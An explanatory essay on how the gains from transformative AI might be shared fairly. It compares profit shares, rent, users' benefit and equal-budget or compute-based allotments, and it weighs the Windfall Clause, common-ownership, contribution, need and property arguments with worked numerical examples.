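# Fair shares of the gains from transformative AI: profit shares, equal-budget auctions, and shares set in compute or data

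## What is being shared, and what a benchmark must settle

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI has not yet had such an effect. If it does, total income could grow very quickly, and most of the increase might go to the few people who own AI companies and data centres. Economists, philosophers and people in the AI industry have therefore proposed rules for each person's fair share. The main candidates are a share of profits or company stock, an auction in which everyone bids with the same budget, and an allotment counted in data or in compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI. Such a rule can serve as a benchmark for judging whether what people actually receive is fair.

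The definition dates from 2016 and comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since changed its name. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most readers take the term too lightly. People who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something modest, but Muehlhauser meant a larger change, on six measures of human well-being and empowerment, than the Black Death or the two world wars caused. Economists tend to define the term by work or by growth. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) defines it as machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal) uses a measurable threshold, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports as productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical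 average. These definitions are not equivalent, because an economy could reach that growth rate while people still had plenty of jobs. The historical definition is enough for questions of sharing, which depend on how large the gains are and where they go.

Estimates of the gains from AI differ enormously. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three scenarios for 2030, without assigning them probabilities. Total output is 1.6 per cent higher than it would have been without AI in the mildest scenario, 8.3 per cent higher in the middle one and 32 per cent higher in the most extreme. Growth on that last scale could bring a windfall, meaning gains far beyond what it took to get the work done and the capital invested. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) uses the word more narrowly. Under its clause, AI companies pledge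 to give away part of any extreme profits, with a rough threshold of a yearly profit equal to 1 per cent of the world's output. That threshold applies to each company separately, but a windfall could equally be spread over thousands of firms, or reach the public as very cheap services without any firm making unusually large profits.

### Profit, rent, output and users' benefit

"The gains from AI" can refer to several different sums of money. An invented example shows how much four of them can differ.

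A company spends $200 million building a kind of AI tutor nobody has sold before. Its investors could have earned 10 per cent a year elsewhere, so they needed to expect $20 million a year to invest. One million people subscribe. Serving each subscriber costs $20 a year, all of it wages, and each would pay up to $150 a year. The company charges $100 a year.

The tutor then accounts for $100 million of total output, which is the market value of everything the economy produces. The company's profit after wages is $80 million. Rent is income above the minimum needed to keep an input in its current use. That minimum is $20 million for the company's capital, so the rent is $60 million. Each subscriber pays $100 for something worth $150 to them, so their combined benefit, which economists call consumer surplus, is $50 million. Now suppose the threat of a rival forces the fee down to $40.

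| Millions of dollars a year | Fee of $100 | Fee of $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at market prices | 100 | 40 |
| Company profit | 80 | 20 |
| Rent | 60 | 0 |
| Users' benefit | 50 | 110 |

The tutor is the same, and rent and users' benefit still add up to $110 million, but the rent has fallen to zero and profit has fallen by three quarters. Most of the gains have moved to the subscribers, so anyone who looked only at profit would wrongly conclude that they had disappeared. Output at market prices has fallen too. Correcting for price changes would show the same volume of tutoring as before, but would still leave out most of the users' benefit, because gross domestic product, the usual measure of output, counts a service at its price, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a model of automation in service industries, uses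 a wider measure of welfare that includes profit, buyers' surplus and workers' rents, which are the part of their pay above the least they would have accepted to take the job.

The example leaves out a loss that the high fee can cause, because every subscriber values the tutor equally and nobody cancels at $100. If 200,000 of them valued it at only $90, they would cancel, and $14 million a year of value ($90 less the $20 running cost, for each of them) would be lost. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach the same result for a whole economy, where a monopolist that produces AI restricts the supply and total output ends up below its competitive level. The price therefore affects the size of the gains as well as how they are divided.

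Nobody can read rent off a company's accounts. Suppose that half of all ventures like the tutor fail and earn nothing. Investors who need $20 million a year on average must then hope for $40 million from a success, so the rent at the $100 fee is $40 million rather than $60 million. Korinek and Lockwood raise this problem for any tax on rent, because a return that looks high after a venture succeeds may compensate investors for the risk they took. At the $40 fee, the tutor would still look like a decent business, but no investor who foresaw that fee would have funded it.

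Users' benefit from AI chatbots is probably much larger than what the vendors earn from consumers, but it is shared very unequally. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a randomly drawn sum between $1 and $500. The average user would have wanted $124.50. Over twelve months and 115 million users, that makes $172 billion a year in early 2026, compared with an estimated $14.2 billion that the main vendors took from consumers worldwide in 2025. By July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab put the benefit at $183 billion. However, the question was hypothetical, and a minority of enthusiasts raised the average considerably. The median user would have wanted only about $11. If everyone felt the same, the yearly total would be near $16 billion, close to the vendors'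 revenue. But 12 per cent of respondents turned down even $500, so the average may be too low.

*Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in the postwar decades captured about 2.2 per cent of the total surplus from their innovations. If AI follows that pattern, a rule that shares out all of innovators' profit will redistribute only a small fraction of the gain. But AI innovators may capture a larger share, because sellers with few competitors can keep more of the gain. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe research on why AI markets tend towards concentration, including high fixed costs, network effects and advantages in data.

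### What decides an input's pay

Part of the gain goes to whoever supplies the inputs, rather than to users or company profit. An input is anything production needs, such as labour, land, machines, electricity, compute or data. Under competition, an input's price tends towards its marginal product, which is what one more unit adds to output.

A translation agency employs ten editors and rents chips by the hour. Its 100th chip-hour of the day adds $5 worth of translations, but its 200th adds only $2 worth, because by then the editors can't keep up with the drafts. If a chip-hour costs $3, the agency keeps renting until the next hour would add less than $3. Other customers do the same. If chip-hours run short, customers who can still make $5 from one will outbid the rest, and the price will rise until it matches what the last available hour adds.

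An input's price therefore depends on how scarce it is relative to the inputs that work alongside it. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) explains economic history by this scarcity, not by how hard people worked. In farming societies land was scarce, and population grew until labour's marginal product covered only bare subsistence. After the Industrial Revolution people could build machines without limit while the number of workers grew slowly, so labour became the bottleneck, and wages in advanced countries rose as output grew roughly 20-fold. Machines that can replace workers would end labour's scarcity.

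An input's factor share is the fraction of total income that goes to it, calculated as its price times the quantity in use, divided by total income. Korinek and Lockwood use a simple model in which output is Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is a number between 0 and 1. The marginal product of labour is then (1−α) × Y/L. If the wage equals this marginal product, L workers together receive (1−α) × Y. With α at 0.4, labour's factor share is 60 per cent however many workers there are. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) let factor shares change as AI improves, and in their model nearly all income goes to physical capital after full automation. This result doesn't require perfect competition, only that pay roughly follows contribution.

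Labour's share of income does not show how much workers receive in total or how that income is divided among them. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share falls from 60 to 45 per cent by 2030, while output is 32 per cent higher than without AI. Set output without AI at 100, and assume that labour would have kept its 60 per cent share. Workers would then have received 60 without AI, and with AI they receive 45 per cent of 132, which is 59.4. The owners of capital receive 72.6 instead of 40. Wages in office and professional jobs end 11.5 per cent below their path without AI, while wages in all other jobs end 34 per cent above theirs.

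### The four choices

Before a benchmark can produce a figure, someone has to decide what goes into the pool, who counts, how to divide the pool, and what unit to express each share in. A proposal that offers only "equal shares for all" settles how to divide the pool and perhaps part of who counts, but leaves the contents of the pool and the unit undecided.

With the tutor at $100, the pool could be $60 million of rent, $80 million of profit or $100 million of output. The largest pool includes wages and the ordinary return on capital, and dividing those up may discourage work and investment. Taking rent does not discourage either, as Korinek and Lockwood stress, since by definition the activity would have gone ahead without it. But a pool of pure profit can be too small to compensate displaced workers. Jackson and Kanik find that when AI has only just begun to displace workers, a monopolist's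 whole profit is less than the wages those workers lose. Users' benefit is hard to include in any pool, because subscribers already have it in the form of tutoring and nobody can collect it and give it to someone else. A benchmark can only count it towards what subscribers have received.

The choice of which people to count matters at least as much. The tutor's profit comes to $80 for each subscriber, $8 for each resident of a country of ten million, and one cent for each of the world's eight billion people. Foreign ownership also limits what a country can share. Growiec and colleagues subtract from a country's income the part that goes to foreign owners of its capital and AI. A country that uses AI but owns little of it could therefore have little AI income to share, even if it divided that income equally.

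The rule of division may be equality, need, or contribution. It may also be a procedure, such as an auction designed to pass the envy test, which requires that nobody prefer another person's bundle to their own.

Finally, a benchmark must settle the unit of the share, which could be money, stock, chip-hours, a fraction of some total, or tokens, the small pieces of text in which AI companies count and price a language model's input and output. Shares worth the same on the first day can soon differ in value. Suppose a resident's $8 equals four chip-hours at $2 each, and also one ten-millionth of the tutor's profit. A year later, a chip-hour costs $1 and the profit has doubled. A share fixed in money is still worth $8, but the four chip-hours are worth $4 and the fraction of profit pays $16. Growiec and colleagues warn that a fixed payment soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy, and suggest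 tying it to total output or to the stock of capital. Those two need not grow at the same rate, so choosing between them raises the same problem as choosing a unit.

### How a benchmark can fail

A benchmark is determinate if it gives exactly one answer for a given set of facts. "One ten-millionth of this year's profit" is determinate, though the figure will be different next year.

The plainest way for a benchmark to fail is to be indeterminate, meaning that no answer fits its rule, or that several do and the rule gives no way to choose among them. A mild case arises in one version of Jackson and Kanik's model, where AI helps to produce more AI. Over a certain range of productivity, AI can be split between the AI industry and the rest of the economy in many different ways, all with the same wages, prices and total output. The choice of unit alone can therefore decide whether a benchmark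 is determinate. In this case, a share measured in money has one answer, while a share measured in the amount of AI that a particular industry uses has many.

Drift is a different complaint, that the answer exists at every moment but keeps changing, like the value of the four chip-hours. Often this isn't a defect, since a share of profits ought to change when profits do. It becomes one when people can't plan around the share, or when the facts behind a calculation are out of date before anyone has paid out on it.

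A benchmark can also be open to manipulation, meaning that an interested party can shift its answer without changing anything that ought to matter. Suppose the tutor company pays a licence fee of $50 million a year to a sister company abroad with the same owners. Its profit falls from $80 million to $30 million, and each resident's share from $8 to $3, though the owners are as rich as before. Growiec and colleagues note that owners of AI software might escape a tax in a similar way, by manipulating the price of AI services, which they think is easier to manipulate than the rental price of machines. The company has chosen the benchmark's answer in this case, even though the benchmark is still determinate and its answer may not drift for years.

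## On what grounds people claim a share

A fair benchmark needs a moral ground, meaning a reason why somebody has a claim at all. A rule that gave the whole windfall to the oldest person alive would be determinate and hard to manipulate, but nobody would call it fair, because it lacks such a ground. People who claim a share of the gains from AI appeal to several grounds, which lead to very different divisions.

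Suppose three people are to share $120,000 of rent from AI. A programmer earns $100,000 a year and wrote three quarters of the text that trained the system. A translator wrote the other quarter, and AI has since cut the translator's income from $50,000 a year to $20,000. A farmer earns $1,000 a year, has never been online and wrote none of the text.

| Ground (thousands of dollars) | Programmer | Translator | Farmer | Left over |
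|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ownership | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Contribution of text | 90 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| A year's lost pay | 0 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| A minimum income of $15,000 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 106 |
| Most benefit from each dollar | 0 | 50.5 | 69.5 | 0 |

Where money remains, the ground settles who gets paid first but gives no reason to divide the rest in any particular way.

### Common property and inherited knowledge

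The oldest of these arguments starts from land. In his 1797 pamphlet *Agrarian Justice*, Thomas Paine held that the uncultivated earth belonged to everyone. Farmers who improved land were entitled to the value of the improvement, but nobody could separate the improvement from the soil, so private owners ended up with both. Paine wanted owners to pay the community a ground-rent for the soil and keep the rest. He proposed to collect this rent as a tenth of all property passing to heirs, and more where the heirs were distant relatives. He estimated England's capital at £1.3 billion and assumed that a thirtieth of it changed hands by death each year. The charge would raise about £5.7 million, enough to pay £15 to each person turning 21 and £10 a year to everyone from the age of 50. Rich and poor would get the same payments because Paine considered them a right rather than charity.

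In *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources* (2009), the philosopher Hillel Steiner extends the argument to the whole world. On this view, people own themselves and what they make, but nobody made the oil, minerals or building sites. John Locke let people take things from nature as long as they left "enough and as good" for others. Once every part of nature has an owner, latecomers can only get their share in money. Steiner would therefore have all owners pay the value of their natural resources into a global fund, to be shared equally among everyone.

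For AI, this gives equal shares of a fairly small pool. The AI tutor's running costs were all wages, so Steiner's fund would collect nothing from the service itself, only from whoever owned the land and minerals behind its chips and data centres. Philosophers who accept common ownership also disagree about how to divide the proceeds. Casal, in *Global Taxes on Natural Resources* (2011), compares Steiner's equal shares with Thomas Pogge's plan to tax the use of resources and spend the money on ending poverty, and defends a third scheme that gives priority to the worse off. Armstrong, in *Natural Resources*, argues that egalitarians should replace equal division of resources with a more complex position. An equal share of the world's minerals would do little for equality if everything else stayed as unequal as it is.

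Knowledge is a much larger inheritance than minerals. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, compared the richest countries with the poorest and concluded that about 90 per cent of income in the rich countries comes from what society has built up. In an essay reposted in *A Basic Income for All*, Simon suggested that this could morally justify a flat income tax of 90 per cent. Simon estimated that even a 70 per cent tax would pay for every US government programme and leave about $8,000 a year for each inhabitant.

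The comparison shows how much income depends on society, but not how much society should get. Suppose a worker produces 10 with the help of modern society and 1 without it. Output falls by 9 without society and by 10 without the worker. Those losses add up to 19, but only 10 was produced, so society and the worker can't both receive the full amount that depends on them.

Locke's condition also fits knowledge badly. Fencing off a field leaves less land for others, but training a model on every mathematics textbook leaves the textbooks as they were. A claim on inherited knowledge therefore needs another basis. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) base it on reciprocity, the principle that people who draw on a common stock should give something back. The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that people can be made to pay for public benefits they receive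 passively. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies actively gather knowledge on an industrial scale and build products from it. This seems right, but it doesn't establish how much the companies owe. The best argument for equal shares here is that most of the people who built up the stock are dead, and nobody alive has a better claim than anyone else to inherit it.

### Contribution

Living people wrote much of the text used to train AI, and they can claim a share as contributors. Contribution supports unequal shares, in proportion to what each person added, but measuring that is the central difficulty for any share counted in data. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh define contributors broadly, including rare-earth miners, teachers, transport workers and everyone whose taxes paid for research. They admit that fishers, young children and the inhabitants of remote islands are hard cases. But they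 argue that because nobody can trace every contribution, the best practical way to compensate contributors is to share the benefits with everyone.

People know too much about who contributed what for that argument to be convincing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh themselves report that two billion people have no internet access, and those people can't have written much of the text that language models learned from. Dividing the money by text alone would send most of it to richer countries, and better measurement would probably make the division less equal.

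A collective bargain would avoid the measuring. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, notes that AI companies want broad exemptions from copyright law while the rest of society wants a living income, and asks why the two sides should not trade one for the other. The public would then sell the exemptions for whatever price it could get, and could divide the proceeds as it liked.

### Compensation for risk and lost work

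Some people have a claim because AI may harm them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider machines that greatly surpass human intelligence and might kill everyone if something went wrong. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She shares the risk without having agreed to it, so fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well. She has to be compensated in the good outcome because a catastrophe might leave nobody to compensate.

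Everyone would face much the same danger from a catastrophe of that kind, so this ground comes close to supporting equal payments. But the amount owed depends on the risk, not on the size of the windfall. If $5,000 is fair payment for bearing a certain risk, it is still fair if the gains turn out ten times larger than expected. Bostrom and colleagues also warn against charging innovators for every risk they impose without crediting them for the benefits they spread, because that could discourage useful experiments.

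Losing work to AI supports a narrower claim. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that AI might leave many people unemployable through no fault of their own, and note that people across the political spectrum are more willing to support those who lose work this way. They also fear that poorer countries will lose the chance to grow by offering cheap labour. Compensation for lost work would match each person's loss, so a translator who lost $30,000 to AI would get $30,000, and one who lost $60,000 would get $60,000. Old differences in pay would therefore carry over into the new shares. A graduate who never found a first job would get nothing, because they had no salary to lose, and after a generation almost everyone would be in that position.

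### Need and the worst off

One person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that human rights to food, health, shelter and education give such people a claim on any technology that could meet those needs. They concede that this claim ends once everyone's rights are met, so human rights support only a minimum. That minimum can rise, however. If AI makes good medical care very cheap, people may come to regard it as part of a decent life.

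An extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more, and this supports a claim with no such ceiling. Economists often represent a person's well-being as the logarithm of income, which makes an extra dollar worth 1/income. A dollar then does 100 times as much good for the farmer on $1,000 as for the programmer on $100,000. Doing the most good with the $120,000 means giving each dollar to whoever is poorest at that point. The farmer gets the first $19,000, which brings the farmer level with the translator, and the two split the remaining $101,000. With a pool of $1.2 million, all three would end up with about $440,000, with the programmer receiving $340,000 and the farmer $439,000. A larger windfall therefore brings this rule closer to equal shares.

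The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. His answer permits income inequality only where it benefits the worst off. If the pool is fixed, this divides the $120,000 exactly as the logarithm does. The results can differ when the division affects the size of the pool. Suppose taking all of a company's profit would pay everyone $8 but end further investment, while letting investors keep a large part would increase profit and pay everyone else $12. Rawls would prefer the $12, as long as no other arrangement paid the worst off more.

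Rawls cared about more than income. Pogge explains in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* that Rawls also required people with similar talent and motivation to have roughly equal chances of political influence, whatever their class. If a few people owned most of the AI industry, they could upset that equality even if the poorest were well paid. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues suggest in *Agentic Inequality* (2025) that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, may become what Rawls called a primary good, something useful to people whatever they want from life. On Rawls's view, justice would then require distributing the agents fairly, as well as the money they earn.

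### What developers and investors can claim

Developers and investors can claim a share on grounds of incentives, desert and property. The argument from incentives justifies only the return needed to keep people investing, so any rent, meaning profit above that level, needs another defence.

Desert might be one ground for a claim, because building AI takes unusual skill and effort. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that large contributions may deserve large returns, and reject only an exclusive claim to the benefits. They also point out how much discovery depends on luck, as when a stray Petri dish led to penicillin. Desert supports the claims of engineers better than those of shareholders, who may have bought their stock only recently.

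The most far-reaching claim rests on property. Nozick held that people may keep whatever they have made or acquired fairly, however unequal the result. But he added a proviso, adapted from Locke, that taking something unowned must not leave others worse off than if it had stayed free for all to use.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh tell a story that shows how little the proviso requires. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which the family kept secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Other doctors could have used the forceps to save mothers and babies who died. Yet by Nozick's test the family wronged nobody, since no patient was worse off than if the forceps had never existed, and other people remained free to invent their own, as the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn eventually did. The owners of an AI model could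 defend themselves in the same way. Their defense would be weaker if they had bought up all the chips, because Nozick objected to someone taking the only waterhole in a desert and charging whatever they like. The proviso doesn't help the translator in either case, since Nozick did not count losses caused by ordinary competition.

The proviso therefore supports a minimum at most. Paine used a similar test and concluded that everyone should receive a payment, but only because he believed that millions of Europeans lived worse than they would have before anyone owned land. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh raise a more basic doubt about property by asking why one person's act of making or enclosing something should oblige everyone else to keep away from it.

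### When sharing becomes cheap

Very large gains would make these disputes less bitter. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy in which 5 per cent of world output would give every person $40,000 a year and excellent health care. Output would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings. People who care only slightly about the poor could then agree to the payment as readily as those who care a great deal, because even slight concern would outweigh so small a cost. If a state could end poverty abroad with 0.1 per cent of its output, giving that much rather than nothing would matter enormously, while the difference between giving 1 per cent and 10 would matter much less. Bostrom and colleagues call this willingness to give a tiny share "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

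They also give a selfish reason to agree on sharing early. As long as nobody knows who will build the most advanced AI, everyone risks losing out, and a promise to share works like insurance. This reason gets weaker as leaders emerge, because a likely winner has less need for insurance. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) already describes the United States and China as dominant.

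The argument that sharing would be cheap justifies a generous minimum but nothing more. In an economy of that size, average output would be about $800,000 a person, so $40,000 would be a twentieth of an equal share. Sharing is also not that cheap yet. In the most extreme of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, world output is 32 per cent above its 2017 level, and 5 per cent of that output would be about $700 a person a year. That would not replace a salary in a rich country, but it would raise the income of someone living on $3 a day by almost two thirds.

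### National or global pools

Several of these grounds, including minerals, inherited knowledge and the danger of a catastrophe, apply to everyone alive, not just people in the country where an AI company has its offices. Discussing the American tax base, *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that hosting or taxing a leading AI company does not give a country the only legitimate claim to its profits, which may depend on workers, users, data and natural resources in many other places. Under its approach, a national pool holds only what remains after foreign claims have been paid. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV invokes the Catholic principle of the "universal destination of goods" and writes, in a passage quoted in Noema's *Pope Leo*, that concentrating knowledge and technology in a few hands contradicts it.

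The argument from principle for national pools is that citizens live under common laws and pay for the courts, universities and power grids that AI companies use. Rawls meant his rule about the worst off for a single society of this kind. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite philosophers who reply that world trade also has binding rules that shape people's lives and that they cannot escape. The practical argument is stronger. A legislature can vote on a national scheme, as the US Congress could on Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, and can tax the companies within its reach, while no world body has those powers. Voters also have a motive to prefer a national pool, since each of them would get far less from a global one.

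The Windfall Trust, which works on sharing the gains from AI, has explored a global fund. Yelizarova, one of its founding researchers, proposes that the fund pay regular dividends to individuals, starting with the poorest communities and expanding as money came in. It could own stock in AI companies, collect a levy from firms that automate much of their workforce, or receive part of national taxes. Yelizarova justifies the dividend on the grounds that AI draws on shared data and collective knowledge. That argument supports equal payments, but the fund would pay people in order of need. Doing so is sensible while the fund is small, though it leaves open when, if ever, the shares should become equal. Yelizarova's precedents are also much smaller than a global scheme. Alaska typically pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year out of oil revenue, and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians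 pays its members between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year out of casino profits. Both communities had a list of members and a government before they had anything to distribute.

Governments may share for reasons that have little to do with fairness. Clare, Manning and Dennis's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of a 2025 report, distinguishes between spreading economic growth, meeting poorer countries' wish for technological independence, and serving the strategic aims of leading states. What a country wants affects what it would accept. Money is the most flexible benefit, but it may do nothing for a country that wants to build its own AI, and sharing chips and expertise could spread dangerous capabilities. Clare and colleagues also note that sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI cheaply by themselves.

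*Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends that the United States share the gains from AI to win other countries' consent to agreements on AI. Payments made for that purpose would go to the countries whose consent is most useful, which need not be the poorest. Wiaterek and Snoeij therefore expect benefit sharing to strengthen American and Chinese power. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually haven't received a fair share of the resulting products in return.

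### Future people and AI systems

Future people have strong claims on some grounds and weak ones on others. *Justice and Natural Resources* (Luper-Foy 1992) includes them among those entitled to an equitable share of what natural resources yield, and they inherit past knowledge as much as anyone alive today. But they wrote none of the training text and lost no jobs, and if growth continues they will need the money less. Giving them a share would mean saving part of the pool. If a fund earns 4 per cent a year above inflation and the population grows by 1 per cent, the fund can pay out about 3 per cent of its value each year and still hold the same amount per person.

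AI systems might one day have claims too. Bostrom and colleagues think that some digital minds could have moral status, meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake, though those interests might have little to do with money. Equal shares would then be a problem, because digital minds are easy to copy. If the tutor's profit pays ten million residents $8 each, and a company then runs ten million copies of an AI that qualifies for a share, everyone's share falls to $4 and the copies collect half the money. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the same problem with votes, and one remedy they consider is to make the original and its copies split a single vote. Under the same rule for shares, ten million copies of one AI would get about $8 between them.

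## Sharing profits and company stock

The most direct way to share the gains from AI is to give people part of what AI companies earn, or part of the companies themselves. Companies already report their profits and stock markets price their shares, so these figures are easier to get than most measures of benefit. The Windfall Clause is the most detailed plan for sharing profits, and the bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 is the most ambitious plan for sharing stock.

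### The Windfall Clause

Under the Windfall Clause, a company signs a contract with a distributor, an organisation that would receive part of any extreme profits and spend it for the benefit of humanity. Signing is voluntary, but the contract is legally binding. O’Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits, because the pledge has a low expected cost while the profits are unlikely.

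They give an example of how cheap this could be. Suppose a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did earn that much, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10 per cent a year and multiplied by the 1 per cent chance, all those payments would cost $649 million in 2019. That is about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year.

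The low expected cost also matters legally, because American directors may give away a company's money only within reason. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day it is signed, as they do with stock options. For example, Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company had recently been valued at about $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax.

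The thresholds are fractions of world output, so that general economic growth doesn't turn an ordinary profit into a windfall. The rates work like income tax bands.

| Band of yearly profit, as a share of world output | Part of that band given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

If world output is a round $100 trillion, a company whose profit is 2 per cent of it earns $2 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $200 billion on the remaining $1 trillion. The total is $209 billion, which is 0.209 per cent of world output and about 10 per cent of the company's profit. Divided equally among 8.2 billion people, it comes to about $25 each.

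The small payments in the second band would give everyone practice before the sums get large and make it harder for a company to claim later that it never meant to be bound. When O'Keefe and colleagues published these illustrative rates in 2020, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second band. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 per cent of world output.

The clause is incomplete as a benchmark. It gives a definite figure for what each company owes, but O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the money should be split equally among people, split equally among countries, or given to poorer countries first.

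### When competitors would sign

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) work out when competing companies would all sign a promise to share their winnings from advanced AI, even though a company that expects to win the race has an obvious reason not to. They build on a 2016 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong and co-authors. Each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that company wins. Safety slows development, so the company with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

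The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much companies mind losing to each other. If e is 0.5, a company values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. When companies know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a margin D, the leader chooses a safety level s = D/e, or full safety if D is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If a company's own safe victory is worth 1, the expected value is 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for a rival.

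Now suppose all the companies pledge a fraction t of the prize to good causes, and each values a donated dollar at 75 cents, a discount d of 0.25. The pledge reduces the effective enmity to e × (1 − t)/(1 − t × d), because the loser also values the donations and so has less to fear from losing. With a pledge of two thirds, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.2. That equals the leader's margin, so the leader chooses full safety. The leader keeps a third of the prize and values the donated part at half a prize, for a total of 0.83, more than twice what it could expect without the pledge. The rival's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.67.

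Bova and colleagues make the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so no company risks being the only one to give its winnings away. They find that companies would gain from joining under a wide range of conditions. This range is wider when the race is more dangerous, for instance because there are more competitors or they are more closely matched. Companies usually still prefer having the clause after they learn who is ahead.

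However, a leader whose margin is at least as large as its enmity would choose full safety without the clause, so it would gain nothing to make up for the money it gives away. In the race above, the leader would also refuse the clause if it valued a donated dollar at less than about 29 cents. The large gains in safety come from pledges much bigger than the ones O'Keefe and colleagues sketched. A pledge of 10 per cent, roughly what the company with the $2 trillion profit would give, would raise safety in this race only from 0.40 to 0.43. The model therefore gives good reason for a very large pledge among close rivals, but little reason to expect the published rates to make AI safer.

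### Moving profits and breaking promises

A company that owes $209 billion a year will look for ways to avoid paying. It could shift its profits to another company with the same owners, as the tutor company did when it paid a licence fee to its sister company. O'Keefe and colleagues would write the contract to cover parents, subsidiaries and other affiliates, and count their combined profits wherever they arose. They also consider that a company might pay everything out to shareholders before the distributor can collect. American law already forbids this, because companies may pay dividends only from what remains after their debts, and a payment due under the clause would be a debt.

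Selling the AI to a company that hasn't signed wouldn't help shareholders either, because the sale price counts as profit and the clause would take part of it. Suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two thirds of that, leaving shareholders $1 trillion. After the clause took its part of the sale price, any sale below $3 trillion would leave them with less.

These replies work for profits that appear somewhere in the accounts, but they do less about a company that avoids making profits at all. In the top band, shareholders keep only 50 cents of each dollar of profit, while a dollar spent on research buys a full dollar's worth of research. Some of that research would be useful, but the company would have reason to keep spending long after more research had stopped being worth the money.

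Enforcement is a harder problem, because the promise is least reliable when the most money depends on it. A company earning 2 per cent of world output could outspend the distributor in court, or bribe and threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company win its case. They admit that the rule of law might not survive such a concentration of power, and no contract can fix that.

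Investors might also prefer companies that haven't signed the clause, since those companies could offer higher returns. If so, the clause would put more public-spirited companies at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues would let companies pay the distributor in stock, and let new investors buy preferred shares that get paid first. They concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if perverse incentives prove unavoidable.

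The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects to waiting for a few companies to become extremely rich and then redistributing their money. It recommends "predistribution", which means acting early to give many people the chance to benefit from AI, for example by selling AI cheaply.

### Low prices instead of large profits

A company can give away a large profit only if it charges prices high enough to make one. Korinek and Schnidman, in *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies*, find that an AI developer can do more for social welfare by passing the benefits on to users through lower prices.

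The AI tutor example shows why. In one version, 800,000 people value the tutor at $150 a year and another 200,000 value it at $90. Running costs are $20 a subscriber, and investors need $20 million a year.

| Millions of dollars a year | $100 for everyone | $40 for everyone | $100 or $40, by customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company profit | 64 | 20 | 68 |
| Users' benefit | 40 | 98 | 50 |
| Total | 104 | 118 | 118 |

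At $100, the 200,000 do not subscribe. Even if the company donated all $44 million of its rent, that would not recover the $14 million of value lost with those customers. At $40, everyone subscribes, investors get just what they need, and users gain $58 million compared with the $100 price.

A benchmark based on rent would credit the company for donating but not for charging low prices, even though the low prices did more good. The same applies to the Windfall Clause, since a company that sold advanced AI to the whole world at cost would never reach the clause's first profit threshold.

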